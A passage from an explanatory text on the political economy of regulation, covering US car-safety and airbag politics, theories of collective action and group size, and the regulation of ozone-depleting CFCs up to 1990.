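Before Johnson had signed the act, the car makers appointed Thomas Mann, a former senior diplomat and friend of the president, to represent them in Washington while officials wrote the standards. He was paid about $100,000 a year. The car makers now said they supported the law as long as the government was "reasonable".

The dispute over airbags is a good example of what followed. In 1971 the Department of Transportation issued a rule requiring new cars to protect passengers without any action on their part, with automatic seat belts or airbags. On 27 April Henry Ford II and Lee Iacocca of Ford went to see President Richard Nixon about it. "Safety has really killed all our business," Iacocca told him, unaware that Nixon was recording the conversation, which Cook describes in *The case for (some) regulation, part 2*. By the end of 1974 the safety agency had no plan for bringing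 such devices to market, according to a study in the catalogue of NCJRS, a federal reference service, and General Motors then joined the other companies in opposing the rule. The Reagan administration withdrew it in the early 1980s. The Supreme Court held in 1983 that the agency had acted arbitrarily, but Congress did not specifically require airbags until 1991.

The car makers had delayed one rule for about two decades, but they had not won back the freedom they had before 1966. Congress never repealed the act, and manufacturers still had to fit belts and collapsible steering columns and recall defective cars. New watchdogs also made it harder for the old arrangement to return quietly. General Motors settled a lawsuit with Nader in 1970 for $425,000, and he promised to spend what was left after expenses on monitoring the company. Wilson noticed that, more generally, foundation grants, direct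 mail and easier access to the courts had made it cheaper to represent a diffuse interest without first recruiting a mass membership.

### Other explanations of why diffuse interests win

In 1985 the legal scholars Donald Elliott, Bruce Ackerman and John Millian attributed the 1970 clean-air law to competition among politicians. They argued that organised environmental groups were still too weak to have forced it through, but that Nixon and Senator Edmund Muskie, his likely opponent in the next election, both wanted credit for cleaning the air. Suppose each man gets 3 units of political benefit if both back a moderate bill acceptable to the industry, and 2 if both back a strict one. If only one backs a strict bill, he gets 4 and the other gets 1. Each does better with a strict bill whatever the other does, so both end up with 2 instead of 3. Elliott and his colleagues thought something like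 this had happened as the two men outbid each other, and that the result was stricter than either would have chosen. They argued that earlier federal laws on air pollution had a different origin, because industries that feared a patchwork of state rules had sometimes preferred a single national one.

Daniel Farber, a law professor, gave the public a larger role. He used the idea of a "republican moment", a short period in which large numbers of people think about public affairs as citizens rather than as consumers or members of a trade. About 20 million Americans took part in the first Earth Day in April 1970, and Congress passed the clean-air law in December. Farber thought politicians were competing to meet a real and unusually broad public demand. Ordinary interest-group bargaining returns afterwards, but the statutes and procedures that citizens won stay in place.

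The two accounts disagree about what it takes to pass a strict law. Farber's account predicts that ambitious rivals will achieve little without a mobilised public, while Elliott and his colleagues' account requires rivals who expect voters to reward them, but not a mass movement. The 1966 car-safety law fits the Elliott account a little better, because nothing on the scale of Earth Day preceded it and several politicians wanted the credit. Johnson told guests at the signing that Congress "took my proposals and brought forth these bills", according to the LBJ Library's *Remarks Signing Traffic Motor Vehicle Safety Act* (1966), though the senators had made his bill much tougher.

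The political scientist Pepper Culpepper argues that business power depends mainly on how much voters care at the time. In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) he compared the rules on corporate takeovers in France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan. Managers usually got the rules they wanted when the subject was obscure, because politicians and journalists deferred to their expertise. That deference weakens when voters start paying attention, since politicians then risk more by ignoring voters than by annoying a company. Unlike Wilson, Culpepper holds that the same distribution of costs and benefits can produce opposite results at different levels of attention. Scandals are one reason voters start paying attention. A recent book, which its author discusses in the Niskanen Center's *Can Corporate Scandals Reinvigorate Democracy*, describes scandals as focal points that let existing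 public opinion overcome its collective action problem.

Gunnar Trumbull, in *Strength in Numbers* (2012), doubts that organisation is the main difficulty. He studied consumer credit, medicines, farming and retailing in several countries and found that supposedly weak interests often won. He thinks the harder task is persuading legislators that a demand is legitimate, and an industry that asks for a favour starts at a disadvantage because everyone knows what it gains. Activists can form coalitions with regulators and some companies around a story about the public good. His argument helps explain cases that have no scandal or hero. It also makes it harder to tell who won, because if a few companies belong to the coalition, the policy may have had a concentrated benefit all along.

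### Gilens and Page on who gets their way

Cases such as car safety show that diffuse interests can win, but they don't show how often. In 2014, the political scientists Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tried to measure influence across many policies. They used 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002 that asked Americans whether they favoured a specific change in federal policy, and checked whether the government made the change within four years. For each question, they estimated the views of people at the middle of the income distribution and at the 90th percentile (about $146,000 a year in 2012 dollars). They also counted the powerful interest groups on each side.

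Taken separately, the preferences of average citizens, affluent citizens and interest groups each predicted what the government did. When Gilens and Page put all three into one statistical model, the influence of average citizens nearly disappeared, with a coefficient of 0.01, compared with 0.21 for affluent citizens and 0.16 for interest groups on the same scale. With the other groups held neutral, a change had about an 18 percent chance of adoption if one in five affluent people supported it and a 45 percent chance if four in five did. The chance was about 30 percent whether few or many average citizens wanted the change. The positions of business groups correlated slightly negatively with public opinion (−0.10).

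Critics replied that the model could not easily separate the influence of two groups who mostly agree. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien re-examined the same questions in 2017 and found that the middle class and the affluent agreed on about 90 percent of them. On the 185 where they disagreed, the affluent got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle class 47 percent. Omar Bashir argued that the statistical method tended to underestimate the influence of the average citizen. Gilens and Page had acknowledged that the two groups usually want the same things, and called the result democracy by coincidence. Gilens and Page answered their critics that winning because richer people happen to agree with you is not the same as having influence. That seems right about causes, but the narrow margin on the 185 questions makes "little or no" influence a strong reading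 of the data. All three measures together explained only about 7 percent of the variation in outcomes.

These results don't contradict Wilson. Gilens and Page did not sort their questions by who bore the costs and who benefited, and an average over 1,779 policies can hide a minority of cases in which an aroused public won. They also found that even when 80 percent of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43 percent of the time. Frank Baumgartner and his colleagues found the same inertia when they followed 98 randomly chosen lobbying issues from 1999 to 2002. According to a Cato Institute review of their book, most issues barely moved, and the money and lobbyists on each side had little relation to who won. Inertia helps a concentrated interest prevent a law, but it also protects a law the public has won, because the industry then needs Congress to act to change it.

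### Problems with the typology

The 1966 case is a problem for Wilson's theory. There had been few car companies and many motorists for decades before Congress acted, so the distribution of costs and benefits can't explain why the law passed that year. The new factors were Ribicoff's hearings, Nader's book and General Motors' hiring of detectives. Other proposals in the same cell keep failing. *Assessing the Lay of the Land*, a teaching chapter from Princeton, gives the example of background checks on buyers at gun shows, which about 80 percent of Americans supported and Congress repeatedly rejected. If an observer calls a policy entrepreneurial only after the public has won, the label can't predict which proposals will succeed.

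The same law can also belong in several cells. If car makers pass the cost of safety equipment on to buyers, the costs are as diffuse as the benefits, and the politics should be majoritarian. But seat belt makers gain a good deal from the same rule, which suggests interest-group politics. The 1970 clean air law is also hard to place. Johnston (2014) argues in *A Positive Political Economic Theory of Environmental Federalization* that older industrial states were already moving towards regulation and gained an advantage over less developed states by imposing minimum standards on them. On this account, the law had organised winners, and much of its cost fell on states that had hoped to attract new factories.

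People's beliefs also affect the politics of regulation. Before Nader, most Americans blamed drivers for crashes, so the obvious remedy was to teach millions of people to drive better. By drawing attention to the second impact, he persuaded them that a few companies could fix the problem. The number of deaths was the same, but the public now saw preventing them as the carmakers' duty rather than everyone's. The Princeton chapter gives this as a reason for abandoning Wilson's terms. Political campaigns help decide who bears the costs and who benefits, so the distribution is partly a result of politics and cannot simply be its cause. The chapter instead sorts policies by whether each side has an effective organisation.

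Gustavsson argued that whether a policy's costs and benefits are concentrated or diffuse depends on what the policy is compared with. Suppose Sweden considers cutting a top tax rate from 65 to 60 percent. The 60 percent rate takes money from a few people for the benefit of many if the alternative is no income tax, but cutting the current rate gives money to those few at everyone else's expense. Wilson classified changes in policy, so he would look at the cut, but this approach leaves out the large body of existing policy that nobody is trying to change. Gustavsson thought Lowi's scheme was still useful for that policy and recommended keeping both schemes. The Kirkus review of *The Politics of Regulation* (1980) called Wilson's scheme facile and practically valueless.

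Wilson did not think interests alone could explain politics, and wrote that a full theory would also have to take account of beliefs. In his account, people can change their minds about who bears a cost, and this is how a policy moves from one cell to another. *A Framework for Considering Where and How Policy Is Determined* gives tobacco as an example. The industry benefited from client politics for years, but its excesses gave entrepreneurs the chance to turn the public against it.

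Wilson's defenders can also say that he was trying to predict the kind of contest, not the winner. A researcher could test such predictions fairly by classifying bills on the day they are introduced, using only their text and likely costs, and then checking whether client bills stay out of the news and whether the backers of entrepreneurial bills refuse to compromise. The outcome of the gun-show proposal contradicts the expectation that the public would win, but the contest looks much as Wilson would expect, with a broad, loosely organised majority facing an organised minority.

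In *Interest Groups and Theories of Power in America* (1987), the political scientist Andrew McFarland compared Wilson's work with the older pluralist view, in which competing groups roughly balance one another, and with the more pessimistic view of Lowi and others that special interests capture one policy area after another. He thought Wilson's was the most advanced of the three, though unfinished. In McFarland's version, organised producers normally face other organised interests, and government agencies have some freedom to act on their own. This can account for both the captured airline regulator and the car-safety law, but it relies on somebody organising to oppose the producers, and a public campaign needs money and staff long after news coverage ends.

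## Unequal members and critical mass in collective action, from 1974

Campaigns for diffuse interests need money and staff, and Olson had argued that large groups rarely supply them because each member's share of the benefit is too small. That argument depends on whether shares shrink as a group grows. They do if the total benefit stays the same, as when members divide a cash subsidy from a fixed budget. But another thousand people can breathe clean air without leaving less for anyone else, so the total benefit grows with the group and each person's stake does not shrink.

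### Jointness of supply

Olson claimed that larger groups fall further short of the ideal amount of a collective good and also provide less of it in absolute terms. Chamberlin (1974), in *Provision of Collective Goods As a Function of Group Size*, showed that the second claim is not generally true. New members' contributions leave existing members better off, so existing members may cut their own contributions by less than the newcomers add. Chamberlin called this the income effect. Newcomers may also use up some of the good, which he called the congestion effect.

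Suppose each person has $100 and wants half of everything at his disposal, including what others have provided, to go into a common good. Someone on his own spends $50 on it. In a group of four, each gives $20. Each has his own $100 plus the $60 provided by the other three, and his $20 brings the good to $80, half of that $160. In a group of nine, each gives only $10, but the total rises to $90.

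With these preferences, everyone would be best off if each person gave $50, which would raise $200 from four people and $450 from nine. The larger group provides more in total but only 20 percent of the ideal amount, compared with 40 percent for the group of four. In this example, Olson is right about the shortfall but wrong about the total. If the members had to divide the good, the same contributions would buy $20 worth for each of four members and only $10 worth for each of nine. Chamberlin concluded that provision rises with group size when new members do not use up the good and falls when they do.

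Laws are usually goods that additional beneficiaries do not use up. In 1988 the sociologists Pamela Oliver and Gerald Marwell pointed out in *The Paradox of Group Size in Collective Action* that the relevant cost is what campaigners pay. Cleaning up pollution costs more when there are more polluters, but campaigning for a law that makes polluters clean up does not cost more when more people would benefit. Lobbying for a tax loophole may cost the same whether one company or a thousand can use it.

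The woman in the five-firm example would not spend $3 on a letter for a $5 benefit, because her stake is small and her letter would change little. She would make the same decision if ten people stood to gain instead of 100 million, provided her letter had the same effect.

### The smallest sufficient group

According to *Hardin* on Wikisum, an archive of graduate students' notes that does not vouch for their accuracy, the political theorist Russell Hardin argued in *Collective Action* (1982) that a group's prospects for collective action depend on k and not on its total size. Here k is the number of members in the smallest subgroup that would gain by providing the good even if everyone else gave nothing. The economist Thomas Schelling had used a similar number in the 1970s. Olson's privileged group, in which one member gains enough to provide the good alone, is the case where k equals 1.

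Suppose a trade association wants a tax change, and the campaign for it would cost $10 million. Five large firms would each gain $3 million from the change, and each small firm would gain $1,000. Three large firms would together gain $9 million, less than the cost, but four would gain $12 million, so k is 4. It would be 4 whether the association had 20 small firms or 200,000, although the total benefit would grow from about $15 million to $215 million.

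If the $215 million were instead divided equally among the 200,005 members, each would gain about $1,075, and k would rise to 9,303. The two associations have the same number of members, total benefit and lobbying bill, but more than nine thousand members could not meet in a room as four companies can.

The example relies on jointness of supply. If Congress offered a fixed fund of $15 million and the small firms took a fifth of it, each large firm's gain would drop to $2.4 million, and the campaign would need all five large firms.

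This number also measures more exactly how concentrated an interest is. In the five-firm example, any one firm has enough at stake to pay for a campaign alone, so k is 1. For the public, if each letter raises the rule's chances by one in a million, k is just over 600,000.

A small k makes success possible but doesn't guarantee it. If four of the large firms in the trade association split the bill equally, each comes out $500,000 ahead, while the fifth pays nothing and gains the full $3 million. Each firm would rather be the one that doesn't pay, so the four still need a way to make sure they all contribute.

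Sometimes a single member has such a large stake that the collective action problem disappears. Oliver, Marwell and Teixeira (1985), in *A Theory of the Critical Mass. I*, repeat a true story from Hardin's book about an industrialist who was willing to give $27,000 in campaign contributions for a tax change worth $15 million to him. Other people stood to gain $150 million from the same change, but he had no reason to care whether they paid.

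Hardin also found a gap in Olson's explanation of large organisations. A union has to exist before it can make membership a condition of employment, so selective incentives better explain how a group survives than how it starts.

### Why a larger group can need fewer contributors

Oliver and her colleagues proposed that collective action usually starts with a critical mass, a small minority who make large contributions while most members do little or nothing. These contributors differ from the average member in how much they care, how much they can give, or both. Someone with emphysema, for example, wants clean air more than a healthy neighbour does. The average stake in a group is therefore a poor predictor of whether it will act.

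Larger groups are more likely to contain someone both interested enough and rich enough to pay for a collective good alone. If one person in a hundred fits that description, a randomly chosen group of 10 has about a 10 percent chance of including one, a group of 100 has about a 63 percent chance, and a group of 1,000 is almost certain to include one.

Oliver and Marwell then showed that a larger group can also need fewer contributors. In their example, computer users want to buy a $125 program that all of them could use, and the average user is willing to give $5. If all the users are alike, 25 of them must contribute, whatever the size of the group. If most would give a little less than $5 and a few would give much more, the smallest number who can cover the cost is 15 in a group of 100, 9 in a group of 1,000 and 7 in a group of 10,000. The number falls because, with the same average, a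 larger group has more people at the top of the range, including one in the largest group who would give $22.

The effect is much weaker when willingness to give is spread evenly around the average. The number then falls only from 20 to 17 to 16. Oliver and Marwell say that willingness to give has a standard deviation of $1 in both versions of the example, but the probabilities they print for the uneven version imply about $2.25. Some of the difference between the two results therefore comes from a wider spread of contributions, not only from the few very generous people.

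The calculation also leaves out the work of bringing the contributors together. Seven people scattered at random among 10,000 might never meet. Oliver and Marwell answer that people with unusual stakes or resources often know one another already. Very rich people know other very rich people, activists attend the same events, and the residents most harmed by a new expressway live along its route. Oliver and Marwell accept that many groups with a shared interest have no such connections and are unlikely to act.

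Collective action remains difficult when everyone's stake is equally small. If each of 100 million people would gain only $5, adding another 100 million like them adds no one with a reason to pay. A clean-air campaign has better prospects because the same pollution harms some people far more than others, and because foundations and wealthy donors may care about it for reasons of their own.

Researchers had already found that larger populations produced more protest. Seymour Spilerman concluded in 1970 that the size of a city's Black population was the only thing that seemed to affect the likelihood of a riot there in the 1960s. A 1969 study of American campuses found that the number of students was the only significant predictor of demonstrations. To explain this, Marwell suggested that if a small, fixed proportion of students at every university is ready to protest, a large university is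 more likely to have enough of them to hold a demonstration.

These findings count against a rule that large groups always fail, but riots and sit-ins are very different from lobbying. The findings also do not show that the protesters got what they wanted, or that the larger groups needed fewer people. The theory's popularity is weak evidence for it. In *Whatever Happened to Critical Mass Theory?*, Oliver and Marwell reviewed the journal articles that cited their work and found that most of the citations were incidental or concerned a single point, although four lines of research had made substantial use of it.

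### When early contributions attract more

A few contributors can start a movement or let everyone else benefit without contributing, depending partly on how much each contribution adds. Economists call the relation between contributions and results a production function. It is decelerating if each contribution adds less than the one before, and accelerating if each adds more.

Oliver and colleagues illustrated this with calls to city hall about a pothole. In a middle-class district, the first call makes a repair 40 percent likely and later calls add less and less. In a poor district with little political influence, officials ignore the first few dozen calls and then start to worry. The table uses their probabilities and assumes that a repair is worth $30 to each resident and that a call costs $1 in time and trouble.

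| District | Call | Chance of repair afterwards | Value of each call to the caller |
|---|---|---|---|
| Middle-class | 1st | 40% | $12.00 |
| | 2nd | 70% | $9.00 |
| | 3rd | 80% | $3.00 |
| | 4th | 85% | $1.50 |
| | 5th | 88% | $0.90 |
| Poor | 1st to 20th | 1% | about 1.5 cents |
| | 21st to 40th | 10% | about 13.5 cents |
| | 41st to 60th | 90% | $1.20 |

Four people in the middle-class district call, and everyone else there free rides. Nobody in the poor district calls, although the residents care just as much about the road. If 40 calls had already come in, each of the next 20 residents would gain by calling.

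A critical mass can get the poor district past the first 40 calls. Suppose two residents each spend $20 making or arranging 20 calls, and 20 neighbours then join in. The chance of a repair reaches 90 percent, which is worth $27 to each of the two, so each gains $7. If the neighbours don't join in, the chance is only 10 percent, and each of the two has spent $20 for a return of $3.

People can reduce that risk by making their contributions depend on one another. In another example, a school is about to close, which would lower the value of Jones's house by $30,000. A $100,000 legal campaign would be certain to save the school. If Jones gives the first $10,000, the chance of success rises by only 1.56 percentage points, which is worth $468 to him. If he and his neighbours agree to refund everyone unless pledges reach $100,000, he spends his $10,000 only if the campaign is certain to prevent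 his $30,000 loss.

Decelerating cases have the opposite problem: a campaign starts easily, but each contribution makes the next one less worthwhile. The most interested people usually go first and use up their money or time on the basic tasks, and the less interested then see no reason to go further. In the researchers' computer simulations, groups whose most interested members gave first raised as much as 20 to 30 percent less than groups whose least interested members gave first. A donor who promises to match other people's gifts is trying to get the less interested to give first. Oliver also found in 1984 that active members of neighbourhood organisations were less likely than token members to believe that their neighbours would deal with a local problem, as one would expect if people step forward when they think nobody else will.

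A group's political standing can therefore affect how it organises. Residents with friends in office may need only a few calls, while residents without them may need a mass campaign to get any response. A scandal may have a similar effect to the first 40 calls. Once General Motors' detectives had made car safety national news, a letter to a senator probably counted for more than it had a year earlier.

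### Competition between large and small groups

An industry that lobbies against a rule usually has opponents, and both sides' efforts affect the result. In 2001 the economists Joan Esteban and Debraj Ray, in *Collective Action and the Group Size Paradox*, modelled a contest in which each group wants the government to choose a different option. A group's chance of winning is its share of the total effort, so a group that puts in 60 hours against 40 has a 60 percent chance. Each member decides how much to contribute and can free ride on the rest of the group.

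The prize may be partly public and partly private. A 10 percent tariff is public within the group because it protects each producer equally, however many there are. A $1 billion grant is private because the members have to divide it. Olson's critics had generally agreed that small groups have the advantage when a prize is private, but Esteban and Ray found that even this depends on how quickly the burden of effort rises as a person contributes more.

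Let α be the percentage by which the cost of one more hour rises when a person's hours rise by 1 percent. If α is 0, the tenth hour costs no more than the first. If α is 1, someone who doubles their hours also doubles the cost of the next hour. Let θ be the public part of the prize as a fraction of what each member would receive. Larger groups have the better chance of winning if

θ > 1 − α.

Suppose a group of 10 and a group of 80 compete for a sum of cash that the winners will divide equally, so θ is 0. In the model, the larger group's chance of winning is one in three if α is ½, one in two if α is 1 and two in three if α is 2. Each member of the smaller group has eight times as much at stake, but when costs rise steeply with effort, they put in much less than eight times the effort, so the larger group's total effort is greater. If the prize is entirely public, the larger group has a two-in-three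 chance even when α is ½.

Esteban and Ray argue that steeply rising costs are common. People who give time have only 24 hours in a day, and people without easy access to credit feel each additional dollar more than the last. Someone who can borrow freely at a constant interest rate has an α close to 0. They therefore expect large groups in contests over job training or welfare, where contributions are mostly time, and narrow groups in contests over tax cuts or tariffs, where contributions are mostly money. They did not test this prediction. By the same reasoning, a large company that pays lobbyists out of its ordinary revenue would keep much of the advantage that Olson attributed to small groups.

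The model also assumes that the marginal cost of effort starts at zero, so every member contributes at least a little. That rules out Olson's latent group, in which nobody contributes. In real contests, people must first learn that an issue exists and find out whom to contact, and even a small fixed cost of this kind could keep millions of people from making their tiny contributions.

If the members of a larger group have to divide the prize, winning more often does not make them better off. In the example where α is 2, the group of 80 wins twice as often as the group of 10, but each member's expected prize is only a quarter as large.

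### Experiments with groups of 4 to 100

Outside the laboratory, groups of different sizes usually differ in many other ways. Isaac, Walker and Williams (1994), in *Group size and the voluntary provision of public goods*, controlled the stakes by running 87 experiments with 1,908 students in groups of 4, 10, 40 and 100. In each round, every student divided 50 tokens between a private account, which paid the student one cent a token, and a group account, which paid every member a smaller amount for each token anyone put in. Most experiments lasted ten rounds.

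When the group account paid each member 0.3 cents per token, a student lost 0.7 cents by giving a token, while a group of four received 1.2 cents in all and a group of 100 received 30 cents. Students who cared only about their own earnings, and expected the same of the others, would have given nothing in groups of any size.

Paying 100 people at once was expensive, and few laboratories could seat them. In most of the experiments, students therefore earned up to three points of course credit instead of cash and had several days to log in for each round, so ten rounds took several weeks. Small groups playing for credit behaved much like those in earlier cash experiments. Three cash sessions with 40 people produced even higher contributions than the sessions for credit.

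At a return of 0.3 cents, groups of 40 and 100 put a larger share of their tokens into the group account than groups of 4 and 10. At 0.75 cents, group size made no clear difference. The groups of 100 gave roughly 30 to 40 percent of their tokens, but few members gave close to the average. In the last round, nearly four in ten members gave nothing and between 15 and 20 percent gave everything.

The smallest sufficient group helps to explain the results at 0.3 cents. Four contributors who each give a token get back 1.2 cents apiece, so k is 4, which is everyone in a group of 4 but only 4 of the 100 people in the largest group. Isaac and colleagues reasoned from a similar calculation that a large group would do badly if the return was low enough. They tested this with groups of 40 and a return of 0.03 cents, where k is 34, and contributions fell steeply over the ten rounds. But k does not explain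 everything. At 0.75 cents, it is 2 in every group, yet the larger groups gave no more than the smaller ones.

In an earlier study, Isaac and Walker had compared groups of 4 and 10. They found no sign that group size alone reduced contributions, but larger groups gave less when each member's return shrank as the group grew. These results fit Chamberlin's distinction between goods that newcomers use up and goods they do not.

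Contributions also tended to decline over time. Experienced groups of ten, with a return of 0.3 cents, gave 57.5 percent of their tokens at first and 6.8 percent after 40 rounds. A group that played 60 rounds went from 51 percent to 19.2 percent. The decline was slower in longer games, so inexperience cannot be the only reason people contributed at first. Isaac and colleagues suggested that some students gave to encourage others, which is less worthwhile when few rounds remain. This does not explain the gifts in the final round, which they thought might be due to fairness or the pleasure of giving.

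The averages for the groups of 100 probably understate how much the active members gave, because students who missed a round counted as giving nothing, and more than a third of the students missed each of the later rounds. Each level of return also had only three experiments with groups of 100.

The results are harder to apply to politics because the stakes in the experiments were not diffuse in the sense that matters for regulation. The lowest return that Isaac and colleagues tried was 3 cents for each dollar given. In the five-firm example, a dollar spent on a letter returns less than two ten-thousandths of a cent to the writer. The experiments are good evidence that large group size alone does not destroy cooperation, but they provide little evidence about people whose stakes are that small.

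### When inequality helps and when it hurts

If five firms would each gain $3 million from a campaign costing $10 million, any four could pay for it and still profit. If the same $15 million in gains were split into $8 million, $3 million, $2 million, $1 million and $1 million, the two firms with the most to gain could do so alone. Inequality therefore lowers k, the smallest number of firms that could profit by paying for the campaign themselves, from 4 to 2.

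Inequality also makes the group depend on its largest member. If one of the equal firms closes or changes its mind, the other four would still gain $12 million, enough for the campaign to go ahead. If the largest of the unequal firms drops out, the rest would gain only $7 million, and the campaign would fail.

Unequal firms also have a harder time dividing the cost. For equal firms, the obvious split is $2 million each. Among the unequal firms, an equal split would leave the two smallest worse off than with no campaign. The firms could instead pay in proportion to their gains, but each knows its own gain better than the others do and has a reason to understate it. People who share a fishery or an irrigation canal can have the same dispute.

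Inequality helps collective action most when the people who care most also have the most to give. In simulations by Oliver and colleagues, groups with a perfect match between interest and resources contributed two or three times as much in total as groups with equal resources. Without that match, unequal resources did not change the average total in decelerating cases, though they made the results less predictable. Poor people are often in the opposite position, needing a policy most but having little money to spend on getting it.

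In accelerating cases, some inequality is nearly essential unless members can make binding pledges, because if everyone has the same modest stake, nobody will make the first contributions. But those who contribute first may also decide what the group asks for. A large firm that funds most of an industry's campaign has little reason to push for the version of a rule that suits its smaller rivals.

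## CFC producers and the regulation of ozone depletion, 1974 to 1990

The chemical company DuPont dominated the small industry that made chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs). In 1985 it held half of the American market and 27 percent of the world market, according to Smith (1998). Maxwell and Briscoe (1997), in *There's Money in the Air*, count fewer than half a dozen major producers. Thirteen firms from around the world took part when the industry began testing replacement chemicals jointly in the winter of 1987–88, as Falkner (2005) reports in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*.

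CFCs are synthetic chemicals that are neither flammable nor very toxic. Manufacturers used them to cool refrigerators, propel sprays, blow foam and clean circuit boards. CFCs last long enough to reach the stratosphere, where they release chlorine that destroys ozone. The thinner ozone layer lets through more of the ultraviolet light that causes skin cancer and cataracts.

Olson's reasoning implies that so few producers should easily defeat a rule that would protect everyone a little. The CFC producers lost the first contest over regulation in the 1970s and won the second in the early 1980s. In the third, the largest producer helped bring about the rules that ended the CFC business.

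### The aerosol ban, 1974 to 1978

In 1974 Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, chemists at the University of California at Irvine, proposed in the journal *Nature* that CFCs were accumulating in the atmosphere and would eventually destroy large amounts of ozone. Nobody had yet observed a loss. DuPont and other producers put $3–5 million into academic research on the theory and asked Congress and the regulators to wait two or three years for the results. DuPont also promised, in newspaper advertisements and before Congress, to stop making any CFC that credible evidence showed to be dangerous to health. DuPont warned that CFC-related industries contributed $8 billion a year to the American economy and employed 200,000 people.

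The delay did not last long. In 1975 a federal task force recommended restrictions if the National Academy of Sciences confirmed the danger. Legislators introduced bills in a dozen states, Oregon banned CFC sprays, and New York required a label on them. That June Johnson Wax, a large maker of household products, announced at a news conference that it would stop using CFCs as propellants. Other companies followed, and Maxwell and Briscoe estimate that this put as much as a quarter of DuPont's CFC business at risk. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) banned "non-essential" uses, mostly sprays, in 1978. According to Smith, American consumption fell by half and DuPont lost a third of its CFC business.

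CFC regulation is entrepreneurial politics in Wilson's table. A few producers bore most of the cost, while the benefit was spread over everyone exposed to sunlight. IGSD's *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) lists weaker immune systems and damaged crops among the other effects of ultraviolet radiation. Nobody in 1975 could have identified the people a ban would save. Scientists and environmental groups argued on their behalf, much as Nader had for motorists.

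However, the aerosol ban was unusually easy to win. A shopper worried about ozone could buy a pump spray or a roll-on deodorant with no more effort than buying the old can. Unlike the letter-writer in the five-firm example, she therefore had almost nothing to gain by free riding. Spray makers could use other propellants, and those that switched early could advertise the fact. The EPA was therefore confirming a change that shoppers and spray makers had already begun.

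The ban left American producers with too many factories. Maxwell and Briscoe find that CFC prices stayed flat in real terms for more than a decade, while Smith reports a 20 percent fall in real list prices. Either way, DuPont could not raise its real prices, and its after-tax operating income from CFCs averaged 1.6 percent of sales between 1974 and 1979. Most European governments had refused to copy the ban, so European producers kept their spray customers. Maxwell and Briscoe put the American producers' loss at about 20 percent of the world market. Smith thinks this experience convinced DuPont that any further rules should also bind its foreign competitors.

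### The stalled second round, 1980 to 1985

In 1980, after a National Academy of Sciences report predicted that CFCs would destroy 16 percent of the ozone layer, the EPA proposed extending its limits to refrigeration, foam and other uses and eventually banning CFCs altogether. DuPont and other large producers and users formed the Alliance for Responsible CFC Policy to resist. The Alliance could make its case without proving CFCs harmless, by arguing that the science was uncertain, that no good substitutes existed and that American rules alone would move production abroad.

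The EPA's proposal was never adopted, as Olson and Stigler would have expected. But Maxwell and Briscoe doubt that the industry still needed a lobby. Most people lost interest in ozone once the sprays had gone. In 1982 and 1983 the academy published new estimates of only 2 to 4 percent depletion, and the Reagan administration had little sympathy for new regulation. Officials who wanted to wait had a respectable scientific reason, and its effect is hard to separate from that of the lobbying.

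The 1980 proposal belongs in the same cell of Wilson's typology as the aerosol ban. The benefit was still diffuse, and the cost still fell on a few producers, now joined by the makers of refrigerators and air conditioners, who had designed their equipment around CFCs. But two things outside the typology had changed. No scandal or dramatic event kept the subject in the news, and consumers had no easy way to act on their concern, since they could not choose the refrigerant in their refrigerators as they chose their deodorant. The typology classifies the proposal correctly but does not explain why one such proposal passed in 1978 and another died a few years later. Culpepper's argument about public attention explains the difference better.

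DuPont stopped looking for CFC substitutes in the early 1980s. Smith reports that it spent nothing on them in those years and concentrated on becoming the cheapest American producer of CFCs. Its scientists had identified several substitutes by the late 1970s, but all were too toxic or too expensive. Richard Heckert, who later became the company's chairman, wrote that the substitutes could never have competed because they cost more. Falkner puts DuPont's spending on substitutes at about $70 million for the second half of the 1970s, but Smith's figure of $3–4 million a year would total less than a third of that.

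DeSombre (2000), in *The Experience of the Montreal Protocol*, argues that CFC producers stopped developing replacements, contrary to the common belief that they had them ready and were waiting for a good moment to sell them. She draws partly on Richard Benedick, the chief American negotiator. Maxwell and Briscoe say that producers had identified promising compounds by the early 1980s. Both accounts can be true, because a chemist may know that a molecule would work as a refrigerant years before anyone has tested whether it is poisonous or built a factory to make it.

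Diplomats also moved slowly. Governments decided in 1981 to draft a convention on the ozone layer and adopted it in Vienna in 1985. The convention provided for research and monitoring but set no limits on CFCs, according to IISD's *Healing the Ozone Layer Through Diplomacy*.

### DuPont's reversal and the phase-out, 1986 to 1990

In 1985 British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply every spring. Atmospheric models had predicted a gradual loss, and researchers disagreed about whether chlorine or some natural process was responsible. Maxwell and Briscoe argue that the "hole" mattered politically before anyone had explained it, because a hole alarms people more than a declining trend does. In the spring of 1986 environmental groups demanded immediate cuts. David Doniger of the Natural Resources Defense Council warned of an emergency that would make the Chernobyl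 nuclear accident look minor. Lee Thomas, the new head of the EPA, said that society could not risk continuing to experiment with the atmosphere, and EPA officials said publicly that only an immediate 85 percent cut in production would stop chlorine from accumulating.

That June two scientists in DuPont's Freon division, Joe Steed and Mac McFarland, began a review of their own. Industry production figures showed that growth in refrigeration, car air conditioning and foam had more than made up for the loss of the spray market. Using models much like those in a 1985 report by the World Meteorological Organization, they found that continued growth would cause significant ozone loss in almost every scenario they tried. They recommended holding production at its existing level, and senior managers agreed. In September 1986 the Alliance announced that it would accept international limits. DuPont,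 which had helped persuade the Alliance's members, followed with its own announcement.

DuPont had accepted a ceiling on CFCs but not a ban. The EPA and environmental groups wanted to end production within ten years, while DuPont preferred a transition of twenty to thirty years. In the Montreal Protocol of September 1987, governments agreed to halve production by the end of the century. The French producer Atochem opposed the treaty until the negotiations ended.

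In February 1988 a group of senators wrote to DuPont urging it to stop making CFCs. Heckert refused on 4 March. *Du Pont*, a critical study by campaigners, quotes his reply that "scientific evidence does not point to the need for dramatic CFC emission reductions". On 15 March the Ozone Trends Panel, a group of scientists convened by NASA, reported that ozone over the northern hemisphere had already declined by 1.7 to 3 percent, and by up to 6 percent in winter. On 24 March DuPont announced that it would phase out CFC production completely.

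The largest German producer, Hoechst, endorsed an eventual phase-out that December and the following April set a target of 1995. By then the European Community and the United States had both accepted the goal of ending production by 2000. The parties to the protocol adopted that goal in London in June 1990 and extended the controls to more chemicals, including two solvents, carbon tetrachloride and methyl chloroform. *The global search and commercialization of alternatives and substitutes for ozone-depleting substances*, published in 2018, credits the protocol with ending 99 percent of world production of ozone-depleting chemicals. DuPont stopped later than some other producers. It was still making CFCs for sale in 1995, which it said it did at the request of the American government, though it had cut production by 75 percent since 1986.

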